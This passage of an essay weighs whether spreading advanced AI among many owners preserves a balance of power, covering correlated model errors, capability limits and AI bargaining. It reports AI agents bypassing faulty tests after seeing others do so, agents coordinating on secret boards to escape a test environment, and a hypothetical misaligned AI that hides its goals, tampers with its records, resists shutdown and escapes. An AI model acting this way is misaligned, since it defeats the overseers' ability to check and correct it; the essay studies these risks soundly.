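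Herd also suggests that many parties could run the surveillance together. Encryption could keep the records private, and AIs that outsiders could check would answer only specific questions, such as whether a laboratory was making a forbidden pathogen. Suppose there were seven monitoring bodies, and any five could open someone's records together. If each had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least five were corrupt would be only about 0.02%. But any three could block a justified search, and the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 2.6%. Requiring more bodies to agree would protect people's privacy better but make it easier for corrupt bodies to shield a terrorist.

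The monitoring bodies would also need someone to act on what they found. A comment on the LessWrong post *how powerful ais get cheap* argues that a government can't regulate dangerous AI unless it is stronger than those it regulates. The comment therefore recommends making that government harder to seize instead of creating more superintelligences that obey different owners. For example, a country could require its legislature and courts to approve certain uses of its AI, and build the AI to refuse orders without that approval. This would directly address the risk from heads of government. The officials who built the system would be the people most able to abuse it, since they could secretly make it obey them.

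Several governments could each have a superintelligence, so that none could rule the world alone. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Herd thought humanity might survive with a handful of government-controlled superintelligences, but not indefinitely. This arrangement would protect governments from one another better than it would protect citizens from their own government.

A final option is to distribute AI widely only up to a set level of ability. Herd would prefer to share power up to the point where AI could threaten humanity's existence. That point would be hard to identify, because the same improvement might help a model both cure diseases and create them. Regulators would also need to be able to lower the limit, not just raise it. If people found a way to combine several permitted models into something dangerous, regulators would have to restrict models that everyone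 already had, which they could not do with open weights.

Whoever set the limit could abuse it by keeping stronger AI for themselves. Suppose a government with 20% of the world's compute allowed the public only models a third as effective as its own. If the holders of half the remaining compute resisted, they would have twice the government's compute, but the government would still win because its AI would be three times as effective. A limit on everyone else's AI would therefore protect the public from attackers but make the government unbeatable. To preserve a balance of power, the limit would have to apply to the government and the developers too, like the ceiling in Plan A.

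## Would many AIs check one another, or fail together and fight?

Even if governments and developers accepted the same limit on AI as everyone else, a balance of power would depend on how the AIs behave. Mark Zuckerberg expects agents with different owners to keep one another in check, as competitors do in an economy. For example, if one agent tried to steal from a bank, the bank's agent could block the transfer and warn the others. In his essay for Meta, he therefore accepts that some AIs may direct their own goals, which he considers "not inherently harmful by itself" as long as the balance of power favours people overall.

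Many AIs can check one another only if most of them are trustworthy, don't share the same weaknesses, and don't join the AIs they are supposed to stop.

### Does wide use prove that agents are aligned?

Zuckerberg argues that if billions of people use and scrutinize their agents, developers must have solved alignment. Wide use would be good evidence against common faults. If an agent lost its owner's money in one of every million payments, and a billion people each made a payment every day, about 1,000 people a day would lose money, and the news would spread quickly.

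Good behavior on ordinary tasks would be much weaker evidence against faults that appear only in unusual conditions. Suppose an agent would help overthrow a government, but only once copies of it controlled most of the army. People could give it a trillion ordinary tasks without finding out. If the agent understood its situation, it might deliberately behave well until then to keep people's trust.

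People also trust things whose harm takes time to appear. Around 1960, doctors in dozens of countries prescribed thalidomide as a sedative before discovering that it caused severe birth defects. By the time people found a serious fault in an AI agent with billions of users, it might be running banks and power stations, and switching it off could itself be a disaster.

### Are a billion agents a billion guards?

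Suppose ten guards each miss one intruder in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given intruder is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the guards are identical copies that make the same mistakes, the chance is still one in ten.

If a billion assistants run on five models, they provide something closer to five independent checks than a billion. Assistants on the same model differ somewhat, because each has its own instructions and information about its owner. But a trick that works on one may work on all the others, and one bad update could break them all at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals and airlines.

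Using models from different companies helps only if those models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept the same false claim. If the first model accepts false claims with probability *p*₁ and the second with probability *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance is:

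*p*₁ · *p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁ · (1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂ · (1 − *p*₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both models accept |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% |

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the average correlation between two models was 0.36 if they were from the same family and 0.26 if they were from different families. But pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method the share rose slightly. A more accurate second model may therefore be more useful than one from a different company.

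### How alike are the errors of different models?

Much recent research has found that AI models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random.

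More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. It also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. If these trends continue, AI agents could each become better at checking the others but also more likely to all miss the same problems.

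Adding models doesn't help much if they tend to fail together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences were related. On one test of 1,000 pairs, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 people on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). The corresponding figure for people was 5.8.

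Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so the models were not necessarily wrong whenever they disagreed with most people. But newer models have also failed together on mathematics, where the answers are clearer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. They all failed the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. That was only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared mistake.

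A correct minority can also be outvoted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was correct 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. If only one agent in 15 recognised a danger, the other 14 might outvote it.

People make shared mistakes too, but perhaps fewer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

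These studies measured mistakes about facts, language and predictions, which are different from harmful goals. Two misaligned AIs might want incompatible things and have good reason to expose each other. But a deceptive AI would be harder to catch if all the AIs watching it overlooked the same kind of evidence.

One partial remedy is to look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, which can be detected without an answer key. However, this doesn't catch models that accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a deceptive AI could pass by keeping its lies consistent.

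### Would agents stop one another from misbehaving?

An agent that notices wrongdoing might copy it. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, who gave AI agents programming tasks with a faulty automated test. The agents could report the fault but were told not to bypass the test. In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a colleague's successful shortcut broke the rule themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

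The results also give some reason for hope. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw such a shortcut. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, but warnings from honest agents limited its spread. Agents can therefore check one another if enough of them are honest and the others listen. Vaid planted most of the first violations deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often agents would start cheating on their own.

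Agents have also worked together against the company that ran them. Platformer reported that OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate hacking their way out of a test environment. When OpenAI found and deleted the boards, the agents made new ones.

An older proposal is a society of AIs that polices itself. Each AI could pursue its owner's goals, but the others would stop any that gathered too much power. Unlike a human criminal, an AI could copy itself, improve its own design and live forever. Its makers might therefore limit its lifespan and make its copying imperfect, or train it to dislike using power. But these limits would make AI less useful, so owners would be tempted to remove them, and one AI without them could outgrow the rest.

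### What if misaligned AIs joined forces?

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a hypothetical race in which two American companies are only a month behind the leader, OpenBrain. The two main changes from the group's earlier *AI 2027* scenario are that the race is closer and that OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. In the new scenario, alignment is also slightly easier, the US government reacts more competently, and AI is better at manipulating people.

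Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The hackers' company has its own AI, Deep-1, which is also misaligned, and the two AIs secretly form an alliance. Meanwhile, the US government orders Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 is trustworthy and correctly suspects Agent-4. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour, so human experts can't be sure which AI is right.

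The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but it has already escaped and soon publishes its own weights. Over a dozen governments run it because they don't want to depend on the United States. It gains control of weapons in many of these countries and helps terrorists make viruses. Agent-4 and Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, then negotiate with Elara-3. They agree to leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe.

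In this story, having several AIs helps. Elara-3 detects the danger, and humanity survives. But the misaligned AIs get more than their strength would justify, because they mind a destructive war less than Elara-3 does. They are also free to break laws and lie. Elara-3's advantages are that it tells the truth and has human support.

The scenario shows how an alliance might form, but not how likely one is. Daniel Kokotajlo comments that its events seem a bit too fast and optimistic, although similar things often happen in his group's role-playing exercises. The scenario's author thinks wide deployment would probably reduce the risk of losing control, because people would see what AI could do and pay more attention to safety. But a close race would also make companies more reluctant to slow down.

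### Could loyal agents fight one another?

Agents that serve their owners perfectly may still conflict, because their owners want incompatible things. Tech Policy Press' *No Zuckerberg the future is not just for individuals* warns of a society of "technologically fortified individuals" who would be better at competing and less dependent on other people. Threats and promises that nobody can withdraw could do a great deal of harm, though ordinary competition may do little.

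Suppose two countries share a river, and each has an AI negotiating for as much of the water as possible. An AI that clearly can't lower its demand has an advantage, because the other side must accept that demand or fight. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how this could go wrong. Each AI commits a successor to demanding 60% before it can see that the other has done the same. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can compromise.

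Each AI could instead promise to lower its demand if the other made an incompatible one. But the other might exploit that promise by demanding more, so both might still prefer demands they can't change.

A country might deter attacks by building an AI that always retaliates and that nobody can overrule. But if that AI mistook an accident at a dam for sabotage, it would start a war that neither country wanted.

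### How could agents make conflict less harmful?

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that all of them do at least as well as before, whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies this to programs that bargain for their owners. If *f* is a rule that changes any set of programs *p* into a new set *f*(*p*), and *u*ᵢ is how well party *i* does, the rule is safe if, for every party and every *p*:

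*u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*)

A surrogate goal is one way to do this. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain it with a small example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead. If the advertisements would cost Bob $500 and his agent gives in 40% of the time, the results are:

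| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bob's agent gives in | 40% | 40% |
| Cost to Alice if it refuses and she carries out the threat | $100 | $100 |
| Harm to Bob if it refuses and she carries out the threat | $500 | $0 |

Alice is just as likely to get what she wants, but Bob no longer suffers if his agent refuses. Bob could give Alice a reason to choose the harmless threat by making his agent care slightly more about the burned money.

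This works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent really cares about the money. Bob also must not become more stubborn just because the threat can't hurt him. If he became more stubborn, Alice would do better to go back to threatening him with advertisements.

Another method is to simulate a conflict instead of fighting it. The two countries could make their usual demands for water, but agree in advance to accept the result of a simulated war if the talks failed. They would not have to agree on a fair division. But the loser might start a real war anyway unless something bound it to the result.

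Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals in language models with 101 scenarios. Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Additional training worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model recognised a harmless threat, translated it into the equivalent harmful one and then decided how to respond. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, such as making an agent react to burned money when nobody was threatening it. The experiments did not test whether a real opponent would trust an agent to respond correctly.

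DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but might first make commitments that rule them out. A developer could also rule them out by accident. For example, a sensible rule that an AI must never change its own goals might stop it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency.

### Could AI make promises easier to trust?

Binding commitments could also prevent conflicts. Two people who distrust each other may both cheat because each expects the other to. If their AIs could inspect each other's instructions, each could commit to cooperating only if the other had made the same commitment.

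This could help rivals form a coalition against a leading developer. In the earlier example, each of five companies stood to lose $50 billion but preferred to let the others pay the $60 billion needed to stop the leader. Their AIs could draft a contract under which each paid $12 billion, but only if all five signed. A company that refused would cancel the deal, so it could not benefit without paying unless the other four made a new deal without it.

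AIs could also negotiate agreements that are now too much trouble to reach. If 300 households needed to share the cost of a flood barrier, their agents could compare thousands of ways to divide the bill in an afternoon.

Companies keep their models secret, so an outsider may not be able to check what an agent has really committed to. If AIs learned to make promises that other AIs could verify, misaligned ones could use the same methods to form alliances against people.

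### Who has no place in the balance?

As Michael Dickens points out, a balance of power among people would not protect factory-farmed chickens, and today's freedoms have not helped most animals. Better bargaining doesn't solve this, because a safe Pareto improvement protects only the parties whose interests are counted. Two companies could settle a dispute in a way that suited both but was much worse for the animals they owned.

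Nobody knows whether AIs can suffer, but if some can, billions of agents that work around the clock for their owners might need protection too. Giving them the power to protect themselves would conflict with keeping people in control, and *The Intelligence Curse* proposes barring AIs even from owning assets.

Animals and AIs would therefore depend on people who chose to help them. Someone who cared about chickens could use an AI to develop cheap meat that didn't come from animals, or to campaign for stricter laws. A farmer could use an equally good AI to fit more chickens into each shed.
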